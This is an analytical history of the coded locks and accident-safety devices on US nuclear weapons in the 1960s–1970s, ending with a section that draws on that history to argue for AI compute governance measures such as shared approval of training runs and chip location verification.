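The early locks would have done better against a stray electrical signal. In 1962 four Mark 28 bombs were removed from an aircraft that had been on quick reaction alert at an overseas base, and all four had their high-voltage safety switches in the armed position. After seven months, Paul Souder of Sandia found that a loose nut in a junction box had connected an obsolete heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the aircraft's controls. According to Weaver, many of these switches ran on small motors that needed only 28 volts from the aircraft, so a bad wire or a bored crewman playing with the control could move them to the armed position. A coded lock would probably have kept the Mark 28s from going any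 further, because a steady current doesn't resemble the series of pulses that an electromechanical lock needs, and a missing arming plug leaves a gap in the circuit.

But there were other remedies for stray signals, and sometimes they were more obvious than a lock. Also in 1962, Stevens writes, Sandia discovered that friendly radio or radar transmitters might set off a small explosive component that served as the main safety switch in the B27 bomb. The government took the bombs out of service while engineers replaced the component with a relay, a repair that didn't require a code.

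A disturbed guard is a different problem, because he is trying to set the weapon off. A lock would stop him unless he had the code or knew how to get around it. In 1961 Stevens thought too many people could learn how, because Sandia's manuals and training courses described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail. That year he added an appendix to the laboratories' safety report on how much two of the manuals revealed and how many copies were being distributed.

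The lock itself wasn't perfect either. The first electromechanical model was noisy, and engineers recognised that the sound might give clues to the code. Codebreakers at the National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to pick it and failed, but John Kane, an engineer at Sandia, then found a way. A sentry having a breakdown would almost certainly not have got past the lock, but he could still have set off the weapon's conventional explosive.

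The easiest case for a lock is an allied pilot who takes off without orders, because he can't get the code in the cockpit. If he drops the locked bomb, the worst result is a conventional explosion and some scattered plutonium. The protection lasts only until someone unlocks the bomb. Stevens says crews had to operate the earliest missile lock on the ground, before the missile was committed to its target. If ground crews unlocked bombs in the same way during a crisis, pilots could use them from then on. The same applies to American pilots.

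The early locks would mostly have delayed a thief. The Sandia lock intended for the Jupiters would have held up a knowledgeable intruder for a few hours, and Bellovin agrees that bypassing the early models was difficult but possible. Later locks disable the weapon permanently after too many wrong codes. By 1961 the Americans guarding the weapons also had a manual on destroying them before an enemy could capture them, by fastening explosive charges to the casings or, as a last resort, burning the weapons with fuel.

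Holifield himself distinguished theft from accidents. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), he told Lemnitzer that the committee wanted the lock "not from the standpoint of the fail safe type of thing" but as protection against saboteurs and spies. "Fail safe" was the popular name for the rule that American bombers turn back unless they receive a definite order to continue. Holifield may have meant that rule or safety devices in general, but in either case he wasn't asking for a lock to prevent accidents.

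So the early locks were most useful for stopping people, particularly pilots. This is evidence against the safety reading's claim that the locks were meant to prevent accidents, but not against its claim that they were meant to stop madmen. It doesn't help us choose between the allied-control and presidential-control readings.

Sandia didn't learn how badly circuits behave in a fire until about seven years after Kennedy's order. Marvin Stern expected an interlock to reduce the danger of accidents, which was reasonable to expect of an extra open switch in 1961. Although the locks were poor protection against crashes and fires, we can't conclude from the engineering that everyone who asked for them knew that.

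### The devices that do prevent accidents

In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, an account from Sandia, Donnell (2011) describes the safety changes that followed the reviews of the late 1950s as minor and says that most were aimed at deliberate unauthorised use. That seems to slightly undervalue the sensing switches that Sandia was putting into warheads for Europe, which were meant to guard against handlers' mistakes. But he is right that the devices designed for crashes and fires came later.

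The push came partly from a problem of arithmetic. In the mid-1960s the Pentagon typically required that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation from a failed component be no more than one in a million, without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, noticed that if it meant per weapon, and there were about 10,000 weapons, then the national risk was 10,000 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a hundred. In March 1968 he set two separate limits:

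- In normal storage and operation, one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For 10,000 weapons this comes to one in 100,000.
- In an accident, one in a million for each weapon exposed to it.

Sandia then had to show that a weapon met these limits, but couldn't. Its engineers tried to use a computer to list every combination of faults that could make an electrical system unsafe. To avoid using a secret diagram, they tested the program on an imaginary electric stove with about as many switches as an early weapon, and found far too many possible failures to analyse. By mid-1969 the safety group under Stevens had stopped trying to predict what a weapon would do in a fire and was looking for a design that would fail in a way the group had chosen beforehand.

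The design has three main parts. The detonators and firing circuits sit behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, in a space called the exclusion region. The intended way through the barrier is a strong link, a tough switch that stays open, blocking current, even when heat or impact damages it. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate, which is designed to fail early and permanently. It might contain a material that melts at a fairly low temperature.

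In a fire, both links heat up. The designer has to make sure that the weak link fails before the strong link, so that the weapon is already inoperable by the time current could get in. The designer doesn't need to know how the fire started or how the wiring will char. Sandia published the idea internally in 1970 and explained it to the Pentagon the same year.

The crew still needs a way to close the strong link when they mean to use the weapon. A loose wire could supply a plain 28-volt current, so the designers chose a unique signal, a long pattern of pulses that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Bellovin describes a signal of 24 bits, which has 2²⁴ possible patterns, or about 16.8 million. A random burst of 24 pulses therefore has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching, and one wrong bit makes the switch lock up. Accidents don't always produce random pulses, and a shorted wire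 might produce a regular pattern, so the designers also have to avoid patterns that a fault could easily generate.

The unique signal's pattern isn't secret, which is why Bellovin calls the signal "a safety system, not a security system". It separates deliberate acts from accidents, so it wouldn't stop a thief or a rebellious colonel who looked up the pattern and had the equipment to send it. A permissive action link has to separate authorized people from everyone else, so its code must be secret, but it needn't be long. Bellovin says that recent codes have six or twelve digits. Six would be enough if nobody unauthorized knew them and the lock allowed only a few guesses.

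The unique signal is close to Donald Wilkes's original idea for the switch that became the lock. At the end of the 1960s, Sandia needed a pulse-operated switch for safety and built a new one as part of a study of a bomb that could survive almost any accident. Sandia would have had much less reason to build it if it had thought the locks already served this purpose.

Stevens explains that Sandia refused to use one device as both a lock and a safety switch because each is a gap in the arming circuit, and the two gaps should close at different times. The gap in a lock should close as soon as possible after a genuine order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. The gap in a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target.

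Not everyone accepted the separation. After Palomares, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller asked for a mechanical device to reduce the risk of a nuclear yield in an accident. Livermore proposed one that would have mixed the two purposes. In March 1967 Jack Howard of Sandia wrote to Teller, urging him to think carefully before changing the policy of keeping the purposes separate.

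A bomb could have a working lock without full protection against accidents. The B61-5, the first bomb with the new safety hardware, waited on alert in peacetime with a working lock but only one of its two safety devices in use. The old F-4 fighters that carried it in Europe had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens thought the loading crew should send the signal on the ground when they entered the lock's code, but the Air Force preferred to turn a switch on the bomb's casing that bypassed the safety device requiring the signal.

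### What each reading would lead us to expect

If the locks were meant to control allies, they should have gone first to the Jupiters and the allied alert aircraft, then to the allies' other weapons, and to American units late or never.

If the aim was to prevent accidents, the obvious weapons to lock first were those on Strategic Air Command's bombers, which were involved in the accidents at Goldsboro, Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule. Someone worried about a deranged pilot using a weapon would instead have started with single-seat fighters, both American and allied.

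A president who mainly distrusted his own commanders would have locked General Power's bombers and missiles first. If he distrusted only field commanders, as the narrower version of the presidential-control reading holds, he would have started with the artillery and short-range rockets near the front, whichever army had them.

### When the locks arrived

The locks can't have been in place throughout NATO by September 1962, as some accounts claim. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) came with estimates that even the smallest programme would take until June 1963, and the one Kennedy chose until August 1964. At the hearing on 18 September, Holifield said that the administration had asked for the money to develop and produce the devices, and that his committee feared a decision to install them in every weapon "prior to obtaining operational experience".

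The work continued for years. In March 1963 the National Security Council gave the NATO programme the highest national priority, and the Pentagon's modified schedule of July 1964 still had requirements running into 1966.

A few locks may have arrived before the rest. In a passage that censors have partly deleted, Stevens says that Air Force units with custody of certain missiles, probably Jupiters, received kits about seven months after the money became available, apparently in 1961. That year seems too early, because in May 1962 Wiesner still described the hardware as of "development quality", with production yet to begin. Seven months from Kennedy's order of April 1962 would be November, which fits Sandia's forecast that the Jupiter lock would be ready that autumn. The delivery of kits to a base also doesn't prove that they were installed in missiles. Once the equipment was in Europe, two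 Sandia engineers had to deal with unreliable batteries and chargers.

Wiesner gave completion dates for five alternative programmes, so the dates aren't stages of the one Kennedy ordered. The table uses them only to show what the government planned.

| Weapons | When they got locks | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiters in Italy and Turkey | Sandia expected to have a lock ready in autumn 1962; the missiles were gone by the end of April 1963 | Allied control, because they were the first target of Sandia's work |
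| Other weapons for allied forces in Europe | Planned for 1963 if locked alone; the wider programme ran into 1966 | Allied control, or presidential control of field units |
| Weapons for American forces in Europe and on carriers | Planned for August 1964; the programme ran into 1966 | Presidential control, or equal treatment of allies |
| Davy Crockett | No lock in the 1962 programme | Very little, because the obstacle was technical |
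| Minuteman | Decision postponed in August 1963; locks or similar controls by 1974 | Presidential control was not the first priority, but allies were not the only concern |
| Strategic Air Command's bombers | Outside the 1962 programme; date uncertain | Against the accident half of the safety reading |
| Some weapons in Greece or Turkey | Still without locks in 1974 | Slightly against allied control |

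These dates don't show whether allied squadrons in Europe got their locks before American squadrons did, which would be the most useful comparison. If they did, that would considerably strengthen the case that the locks were meant to control allies. If the Pentagon instead worked through one type of weapon at a time, regardless of who would fire it, the case that the locks were meant to ensure presidential control would look stronger.

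### How much the rows prove

The plan to put locks on the Jupiter missiles first supports the allied-control explanation more than the locks' actual effect does. The United States withdrew the missiles after the Cuban crisis, about two months before Wiesner's smallest programme could have finished, so the locks protected them for a few months at most.

Kennedy could have held back the Davy Crockett until someone built a lock that fitted it, as he had held back warheads for allied forces in 1961. He didn't mention doing so in his order of June 1962, which suggests that he wasn't prepared to delay the weapon for lack of a lock. The missing lock isn't evidence of whom he distrusted.

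Minuteman is a useful test of motive because no ally was involved with it. On 10 August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on locks for the missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. Five months earlier, the locks for NATO had the highest national priority. If Kennedy had mainly wanted to control American commanders everywhere, the Minuteman locks should have come before the NATO ones.

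But the Pentagon was seriously considering a lock for Minuteman under Kennedy, little more than a year after he ordered locks for the weapons in NATO. Someone thought that American crews in American silos might need one, and this was while people still remembered that the locks had been meant for controlling allies. By 1974, Bellovin says, the strategic missiles in the United States had locks or other use controls, though with a launch code of all zeros, while the Navy's submarine missiles had no coded locks until the 1990s.

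The bombers are the strongest evidence against the view that the locks were meant to prevent accidents. Strategic Air Command flew them around the clock with bombs on board, and they crashed repeatedly, but Kennedy's programme did not cover them. A few bombs may already have had something like a lock, if Stern was right about the extra item in the "Go" signal. Bellovin gives no date for locks on the bombers. Better switches were probably the right remedy for Goldsboro, rather than a coded lock, but this supports the view that the locks had another purpose, since it means that the government had other devices in mind for accidents. Sandia was still asking for those devices in November 1974, for older bombs on quick reaction alert, when the ones in Europe should have had locks for years.

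Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still lacked locks in 1974, twelve years after the order. That is hard to explain if the locks were meant only to control allies, because a coup or a war between allies seemed most likely in those countries. Bellovin doesn't say what kind of weapons they were. They may have been types for which Wiesner had offered only a safe for the arming plug, with a proper lock to follow. Replacements came slowly, and in 1981 half of all the locks in service were still the mechanical combination locks that Wiesner had meant as a stopgap. The missing locks in 1974 may have been due more to this slowness than to Kennedy's intentions.

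## How the military came to accept the locks, and what followed

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all objected to the locks, as did Power at Strategic Air Command and Norstad at NATO. Kennedy could overrule them, but he still needed officers to install the locks and look after the codes. Some officers accepted the locks once they saw what locked weapons would let them do.

### The Joint Chiefs' objection

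The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they cared more about readiness. They thought the weapons in Europe were already "adequately safe", given what the forces there had to be able to do.

The argument is sound for a single weapon. A lock is one more thing that has to work before the weapon can fire. Suppose a bomb would go off as intended 95 times in 100, and the code would arrive and open the lock in time 98 times in 100. The locked bomb would then work about 93 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.98). A better lock could bring that figure closer to 95, but not above it.

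The early locks were also slow. Agnew demonstrated one to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in a closed session in Washington. Two custodians connected the weapon to a decoder by cable, and each dialled the two digits he knew of a four-digit code. The gears inside the lock then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to open it. An alert crew had fifteen minutes to launch, so a slow lock could use up a sixth of that time, on top of any wait for the code.

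In mid-1961 the Chiefs set out their views on custody in a paper that Pender reviewed together with Stern's proposal for an interlock. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, the Chiefs found everything about the custody, control and security of the weapons satisfactory and saw no need for Stern's interlock or any other change. Pender also noticed that they were suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command. A code sent straight from Washington to a weapon could do that. The Chiefs had reacted similarly to the new NATO policy that Kennedy approved in April, replying that the existing strategy "adequately contemplates a flexible response".

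The paper seems to have had the opposite effect on Pender from the one the Chiefs wanted. The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018) quotes him on what disturbed him most, which was the paper's general tone. It gave him the feeling that commanders in the field would use their weapons "almost automatically when they consider they are under attack", without waiting for the president. He much preferred Stern's electronic interlock, partly because someone, possibly the president himself, could release it from a distance. He thought a mechanical lock would not stop a field commander from firing too soon, presumably because the commander could get the combination.

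This evidence, from the summer before Partridge's report, also supports the presidential-control reading. But it is only one lawyer's impression, and nobody can check it against the Chiefs' paper, which is missing from the released copy of his memorandum.

### What the device was called

Garwin remembers that the military disliked the idea of the lock and its name even more. He says that it was first called the "preventive action link", and that changing "preventive" to "permissive" largely overcame the opposition. Other accounts agree that the name changed but give the original first word as "prescribed", "proscribed" or "prohibited". "Prescribed" and "proscribed" differ by one letter and are nearly opposite in meaning, so at least one is probably a slip. Garwin was a participant, which counts in favour of "preventive", but he was writing more than fifty years later.

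The documents of the time don't show which word came first, but they help with the date. In the State Department's record of the briefing on 21 February 1961, Stern already calls the device the "interlock-permissive link". Rusk wrote of "permissive links" that October. Kennedy's order of April 1962 uses "permissive action links", and the subject line of the White House order of June 1962 is "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO". None of the four other words appears in these papers.

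So "permissive" was in official use within about three months of the committee's tour. If the lock had an earlier name, it either lost it very quickly or went by both names for a while. (In one version of the story, Sandia was still using the old name at hearings in Congress that spring.)

The new name probably did little to win the military over. The Chiefs said in mid-1961 that they were satisfied with existing arrangements, and Lemnitzer was still telling the Joint Committee about his doubts in September 1962, a year and a half after officials began calling the links permissive. A friendlier name may have made the lock easier to discuss, but it didn't resolve the objection that a code might fail to arrive.

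The Pentagon also tried to persuade NATO in person. Agnew spent 1961 to 1964 in Paris as scientific adviser to NATO's supreme commander. He had been reluctant to go because he feared that Los Alamos would forget him, but Garwin says that colleagues in the Defense Department urged him to take the job so that he could overcome NATO's opposition to the locks. Agnew, who had done the most to promote the locks, advised Norstad and then, judging by the dates, Lemnitzer, both of whom had opposed them.

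### More weapons in more places

Garwin also mentions an unnamed Air Force commander who realised that he could deploy his weapons more widely if they had locks. In Garwin's description, the pilot enters the code on the way to the target. An aircraft could therefore take off with a locked bomb, and a higher headquarters could decide whether to use it while the aircraft was in the air. This dealt with Holifield's old complaint about what happened "after the wheels are up", at least until someone sent the code.

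Commanders had a good military reason to want their weapons spread out. A few large storage sites are easy to destroy in a surprise attack or overrun in the first days of a war. If the weapons are at many sites, close to the units that will fire them, more should survive and the crews can reach them sooner. But each new site is another place where somebody might seize a weapon or fire it without orders, and sites near the front are the most exposed. A lock reduces that risk, so it makes a wider spread easier to accept.

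The Chiefs assumed that the number of weapons and their positions would stay the same, in which case a lock can only reduce readiness. But if the president will allow more weapons, nearer to their crews, provided they have locks, the force as a whole may be more ready even though each weapon is slightly less so.

Kennedy and Johnson wrote something like this bargain into their orders. Kennedy had stopped new shipments for allied forces in May 1961, and in April 1962 he allowed some of them in the same memorandum that told the Atomic Energy Commission to develop the links. Johnson's authorisations of June 1964 and June 1965 both came with requirements about locks. The 1965 authorisation called for links as early as practicable on weapons for both American and allied forces on the European continent, starting with weapons on quick reaction alert. By 1965, at least, the government was setting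 priorities by readiness rather than nationality, which fits the allied-control reading less well than the 1962 plans do.

### What the numbers show

If the bargain was real, the number of American warheads in Europe should have risen after 1962, and it did. Censors have deleted most of the yearly totals from the history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), but we can work them out from a handful of McNamara's public and private statements and a few percentages.

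| Date | American warheads in Western Europe | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961, before the halt | Roughly 3,300 to 3,900 | Worked back from later figures |
| 1962 | Deleted by censors | None |
| December 1963 | 60 per cent more than in 1961 (tactical weapons) | The Pentagon's history |
| December 1964 | About 5,400 | McNamara's statement that the total had grown by about 10 per cent by May 1965 |
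| May 1965 | Just over 5,900 | McNamara to NATO's defence ministers |
| September 1966 | Nearly 7,000 | McNamara in Rome |

The range for January 1961 comes from two calculations. McNamara said that adding about 1,800 warheads to the 5,900 would bring the total to about double the January 1961 level, and half of 7,700 is 3,850. The second calculation uses the total at the end of 1963, which was no more than about 5,400 if the total didn't fall during 1964. That was 60 per cent above the 1961 level, which must then have been about 3,350 or less. The two results differ, perhaps because officials were rounding or counting different kinds of weapon. Steady growth would have put the total at about 4,500 in mid-1962, but the halt for allied forces makes steady growth unlikely.

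The number of warheads roughly doubled in the five and a half years after the halt, but this doesn't show that the locks caused the increase.

The demand for warheads predated the locks. In June 1958 the Joint Chiefs recommended a total American stockpile of 51,000 to 73,000 warheads by 1968. In March 1961 Gilpatric told Bundy that, on existing plans, American requirements for nuclear weapons would double by 1969. He thought only a change in the doctrine for using tactical weapons could reduce them significantly. The United States had also promised warheads for aircraft and missiles that its allies were buying. American units kept receiving weapons without locks throughout the halt.

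The locks also came too late to have caused the growth. Most of the weapons added up to December 1963 must have had no locks, because the wider programme was still far from finished. A promise of locks could still have made these shipments easier to approve.

Kennedy also remained free to reject the Pentagon's dispersal plans after ordering the locks. On 6 June 1962, the day he gave the order, Gilpatric gave him a new plan with increases only for American forces. The Chiefs pressed for it, and Paul Nitze at the Pentagon advised quick approval. Kennedy turned it down on 26 December and extended the existing authorisations instead.

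The locks probably mattered most for the allies' share of the weapons. An updated plan of January 1964 provided almost three times as many weapons for allied forces as Kennedy had authorised, and slightly fewer for American forces abroad. Others already wanted the increase, but in 1961 Kennedy had been unwilling to send the allies any new weapons. The promise of locks is the most likely reason he dropped his objection, though he may also have feared a quarrel in the alliance, which Gilpatric had warned him about.

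The number of weapons in Europe stopped growing because of an argument about strategy. In October 1964 McNamara circulated a draft paper, arguing that Europe already had more weapons than the forces there could use. In June 1965 Johnson set the first ceiling on the total that the Pentagon was allowed to send. The Chiefs complained the next year that the ceiling was arbitrary and illogical.

### The weapons near the front

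The bargain worked worst for the weapons meant for use closest to the enemy. Of the warheads McNamara counted in May 1965, 975 were artillery shells and 340 were demolition charges, together more than a fifth of the total. The State Department had been uneasy about this part of the build-up for some time. In July 1964 Rusk asked McNamara to hold back further increases in eight-inch shells, Honest John rockets, Nike-Hercules missiles and demolition charges until the two departments had agreed on how NATO would use them.

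The first three are the same weapons for which Wiesner had been able to offer only a safe for the arming plug. Rusk's reason was strategic, and he may not have been thinking about locks. Some of these weapons may also have had better protection by 1964. But if Wiesner's stopgaps were still in use, the government was planning to send more of the weapons it had found hardest to lock. Shipments of the demolition charges were also hard to stop. McNamara told Rusk on 24 May 1965 that he had deferred all further shipments to Europe, but they kept arriving for another five weeks.

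More weapons in more places also meant more chances of the kinds of accident that locks could not prevent. If the risk per weapon stays the same, doubling the number of weapons doubles the expected number of accidents. When Johnson approved the dispersals of June 1964, he noted "with concern" how many weapons the Pentagon planned to send for allied forces, and told Rusk and McNamara to make sure that excessive stockpiles abroad did not make a nuclear accident more likely. To the extent that the promise of locks helped bring about these deployments, a measure against unauthorised use made accidents somewhat more likely.

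### The code of eight zeros

Strategic Air Command had no such incentive to accept locks. Its Minuteman missiles stood in silos in the United States, and a lock would not have let it put them anywhere more useful. The Department of Defense put off its decision in 1963, but the missiles eventually got a coded control on their launch rather than a lock inside the warhead.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said that Strategic Air Command made this control meaningless. In his account, the command feared that the codes would not be available when crews needed them, so it set the code to 00000000 at every launch control centre. The crews' launch checklist included confirming that the setting was still all zeros, and this went on until 1977.

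The Air Force denied it. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014 that the Air Force had told the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, "as claimed by Dr. Bruce Blair". But the Air Force did not say what the code had been set to, and its statement and Blair's could both be true. Nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war, so crews may never have used eight zeros to enable one for that purpose, even if that code would have worked.

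Blair's account is more specific than the official denial, and if it is wrong, the Air Force could easily refute it by releasing the checklists from before 1977. Until it does, his account seems more likely than not to be true, though it rests on one man's testimony.

Even if he was right, a single officer could not have started a war. Two officers in the control centre had to turn their keys together, and a crew in another centre had to do the same. But these safeguards did not depend on the code. If the code was set to zero, nothing physical would have stopped four officers from launching together without the president, which is what a lock on an American missile is supposed to prevent.

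If the story is true, it shows how much a lock depends on the people who set it. Wiesner had told Kennedy that one advantage of the locks was that Washington could always give the code to the field. Strategic Air Command would have done much the same on its own initiative, for the reason the Chiefs had given in 1961, that readiness came first. Power's successors may have treated the code as a formality because, unlike commanders in Europe, they had been offered nothing in return for accepting locks.

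### Peurifoy's campaign

No such bargain supported the safety devices that Sandia designed around 1970, and no president had ordered them. Robert Peurifoy, an engineer who had once insisted on adding switches to a warhead instead of relying on its guards, became head of weapon development at Sandia in 1973. He read the classified reports on every major accident and concluded, "We are living on borrowed time."

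He told his superior, Glenn Fowler, that every nuclear weapon carried by aircraft needed the new devices. He said Sandia could no longer presume the weapons were safe, but he was careful not to call them unsafe. This was a fair summary of what the fire tests had found.

Fowler supported Peurifoy's proposal, but the other vice-presidents didn't when they considered it in February 1974. Some were indifferent and some were hostile. The strongest opponents said that altering the old weapons would imply that Sandia had been wrong about safety for years. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, that the laboratory should not spend its research money on bombs it had already delivered, and that the Pentagon was responsible for the safety of the stockpile anyway. In April Peurifoy and Fowler went to Major General Ernest Graves, who dealt with weapon safety at the Atomic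 Energy Commission, but he only listened and took no action.

That November Fowler signed a letter to Graves, at some risk to his career. He wrote that the designers of most of these bombs had expected them to stay in storage, apart from short periods in transit. Crews were now keeping them on alert aircraft, where fire and stray current were real dangers. He said the government should alter or retire several weapons at once, including the Genie air-defence rocket, the bomber-carried Hound Dog missile and the nine-megaton Mark 53 bomb. He also wanted the government to replace the Mark 28, the bomb that Strategic Air Command used most. Until then, he wrote, crews should load nuclear weapons only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

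The letter caused an uproar, because it meant that no senior official could claim after an accident that he hadn't been warned. The campaign still lasted through the 1980s, and in December 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to Congress that only about half of the weapons in the stockpile had the new electrical safety devices. The locks, by contrast, had gone from Agnew's tour to a presidential order in a year and a half.

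The locks may have delayed the safety devices. They had taken up money and a president's attention, and two of Sandia's safety specialists, Cotter and Smith, had moved to work on them. The locks may also have made people complacent. Garwin's Air Force commander thought that locked weapons were safer as well as easier to deploy, and an official who heard "safety" used for both unauthorized use and accidents could easily have believed that the locks had solved both problems.

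Most of the evidence is against this. Sandia began the fire tests and design work the devices depended on only in about 1969, so nobody could have installed them in 1962, even without the locks. After 1974, opponents objected over money, reputation and whose job it was. As far as we know, none of them said that the locks had made the devices unnecessary. The worst weapons on Fowler's list belonged mainly to bombers and air-defence forces at home, which Kennedy's programme had left out, so the two efforts mostly involved different weapons.

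Agnew's record also counts against a simple rivalry. He had done the most for the locks, but he didn't think they were enough. As director of Los Alamos in the 1970s he supported a new conventional explosive for warheads, TATB, which is so hard to set off that people could drop it, hammer it or burn it without a detonation. The explosives in existing weapons would go off from an impact about a tenth as strong. TATB was meant to prevent detonations in accidents like those at Palomares and Thule, where a lock would have been no help.

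The work on locks and the work on safety therefore seem to have been largely independent, which put safety at a disadvantage. The argument for the locks, which was about who could fire a weapon, had persuaded Congress and a president, and some commanders saw a benefit in it for themselves. This didn't help Peurifoy, who was asking the same institutions to pay for protection against fires and loose wires and had nothing to offer them in exchange. It is harder to rule out that the locks made officials complacent about safety than that the two efforts competed for money. If the locks did delay the safety work, they most likely did so in the mid-1960s, before Sandia began its fire tests. Researchers could look for evidence of a delay in the budgets and staffing of Stevens's group in those years.

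## The case for offering AI safety measures to security agencies as tools of control

Kennedy adopted the coded locks far more readily than later officials adopted Peurifoy's safety devices. People who want governments to make AI safer could learn from this by offering officials measures that give them control over a danger that already worries them and that also improve safety.

Writers on AI policy have already drawn on permissive action links, though for a slightly different purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites them as a precedent for shared control of the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. These runs need thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find, count and withhold. Data and algorithms are much harder to control this way because anyone can copy them.

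### Shared control of training runs

The proposal divides up the switch that starts a run. It would work roughly like this:

1. The authorities decide which runs are risky enough to need approval.
2. They share out the right to approve them, for example among government regulators, independent auditors and an international body.
3. A developer tells these parties enough about a planned run for them to judge the risk, without giving away trade secrets.
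4. Each party that approves adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A party that refuses to sign has vetoed the run.
5. The chips check the signatures and start work only if all of them are there.

Sastry and colleagues describe the nuclear lock as a system that several authorised people must open together, which reduces the risk of "human error or malicious intent". This is closer to the two-man rule. In Agnew's demonstration two custodians each dialled half of the code, but the lock's own contribution was to let someone far from the weapon keep the code, which one person could do alone. A better precedent for shared control is Albert Wohlstetter's suggestion in February 1961 that the host country should have a second code, which Kennedy's order did not include. The quoted phrase also groups accidents with deliberate misuse, much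 as officials in the 1960s did with the word "safety".

The comparison can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that writers often compare AI with nuclear technology for purposes that don't depend on the two being alike. The purpose here is to show that a drastic-sounding restraint has been acceptable before. The code locks are enough to show this, because a government once put them on its own most powerful weapons over the objections of its armed forces.

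Requiring every signature makes a run easy to block. If each of five parties independently had a 95% chance of being available and willing to approve a harmless run, all five would sign only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If three signatures were enough, the run would go ahead more than 99% of the time, but no single party could veto it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one group of researchers' proposal for licences that would need approval from either all or a majority of a set of governments.

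The military's main objection to the locks is weaker when applied to AI. Lemnitzer feared that a code might fail to arrive during a Soviet attack, when an hour's delay could lose the war. Starting a harmless training run a week late usually reduces its value only slightly, though officials who think a rival is only weeks behind would disagree.

Sastry and colleagues called their own idea speculative and thought that only extreme circumstances might justify it. They saw that it could spread power, by stopping one developer from taking a risk on everyone's behalf, or concentrate power in whoever held a veto. They also disagreed considerably among themselves about which of the paper's proposals were desirable.

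Two years later, in April 2026, Ansari sorted twenty ways of governing AI through hardware into four levels of readiness and put shared control of training runs in the lowest, "speculative", noting, "No prototype exists". Nobody had settled who would choose the signatories, how they would protect their keys, or what should happen if one of them didn't respond.

### What Congress took up instead

Location verification, a less ambitious measure, has done much better. It lets a chip's owner or a government check roughly where the chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari rates the software version as achievable in the near term and cites an estimate that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less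 than $1 million.

Officials already had a use for location verification, because smugglers were getting advanced American chips into China despite export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as a way to enforce those controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require some form of location verification for exported chips. The department could choose among inspections, statements from the companies, and signals from the chips.

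The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing *Politico*.

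Some people who support the bill care about more than smuggling. Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a few of the bill's deadlines fall after the date by which Rehman expects very powerful AI. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Rehman, who has no legal background, also wanted inspectors to arrive at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. Few senators would cite the arrival of very powerful AI as a reason to amend an anti-smuggling bill, but they and Rehman could both support tighter deadlines.

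Congress is close to acting on location checks, which serve an aim officials already have, while shared control of training runs remains an idea in papers. This looks like the contrast between the locks and Peurifoy's safety devices. But location checks are also far easier to build and mostly burden buyers abroad, so we can't infer from their progress how much the security argument helped.

### One chip feature, several reasons to want it

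Location verification is one hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into AI chips that reports on, limits or switches off their use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, examines several of these mechanisms. Nearly all of them have more than one use. The table sorts some of those uses by who would be most likely to ask for them.

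| What the feature does | Why a security official might want it | Why a safety advocate might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports where a chip is | To catch smuggling | To check that the parties to an agreement have declared their chips honestly |
| Reports how much computing a training run used | To verify limits on military AI | To let outsiders oversee the riskiest development |
| Encrypts and verifies the links between chips | To protect models from theft | To confirm how large a cluster of chips really is |
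| Lets a chip run only with a current licence | To deny chips to untrusted users | To enforce safety standards |

O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to develop tools that governments and companies "can choose to use (or not use) in the future", without asking officials to agree on a purpose in advance. Wiesner recommended the lock to Kennedy on similar grounds, since Washington could decide later which level of command would hold the code.

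They also suggest a bargain like the one that made locks attractive to some commanders. If the American government could find out where chips had gone, it would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers use as stopovers, and manufacturers could keep selling there. Location checks might let Nvidia sell its chips in more countries, just as locks let the Air Force put its weapons in more places. The industry association's opposition suggests that most manufacturers don't yet see it that way. O'Gara and colleagues themselves thought governments would need to be very confident in the checks before relaxing any controls.

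### How governments talk about AI risk

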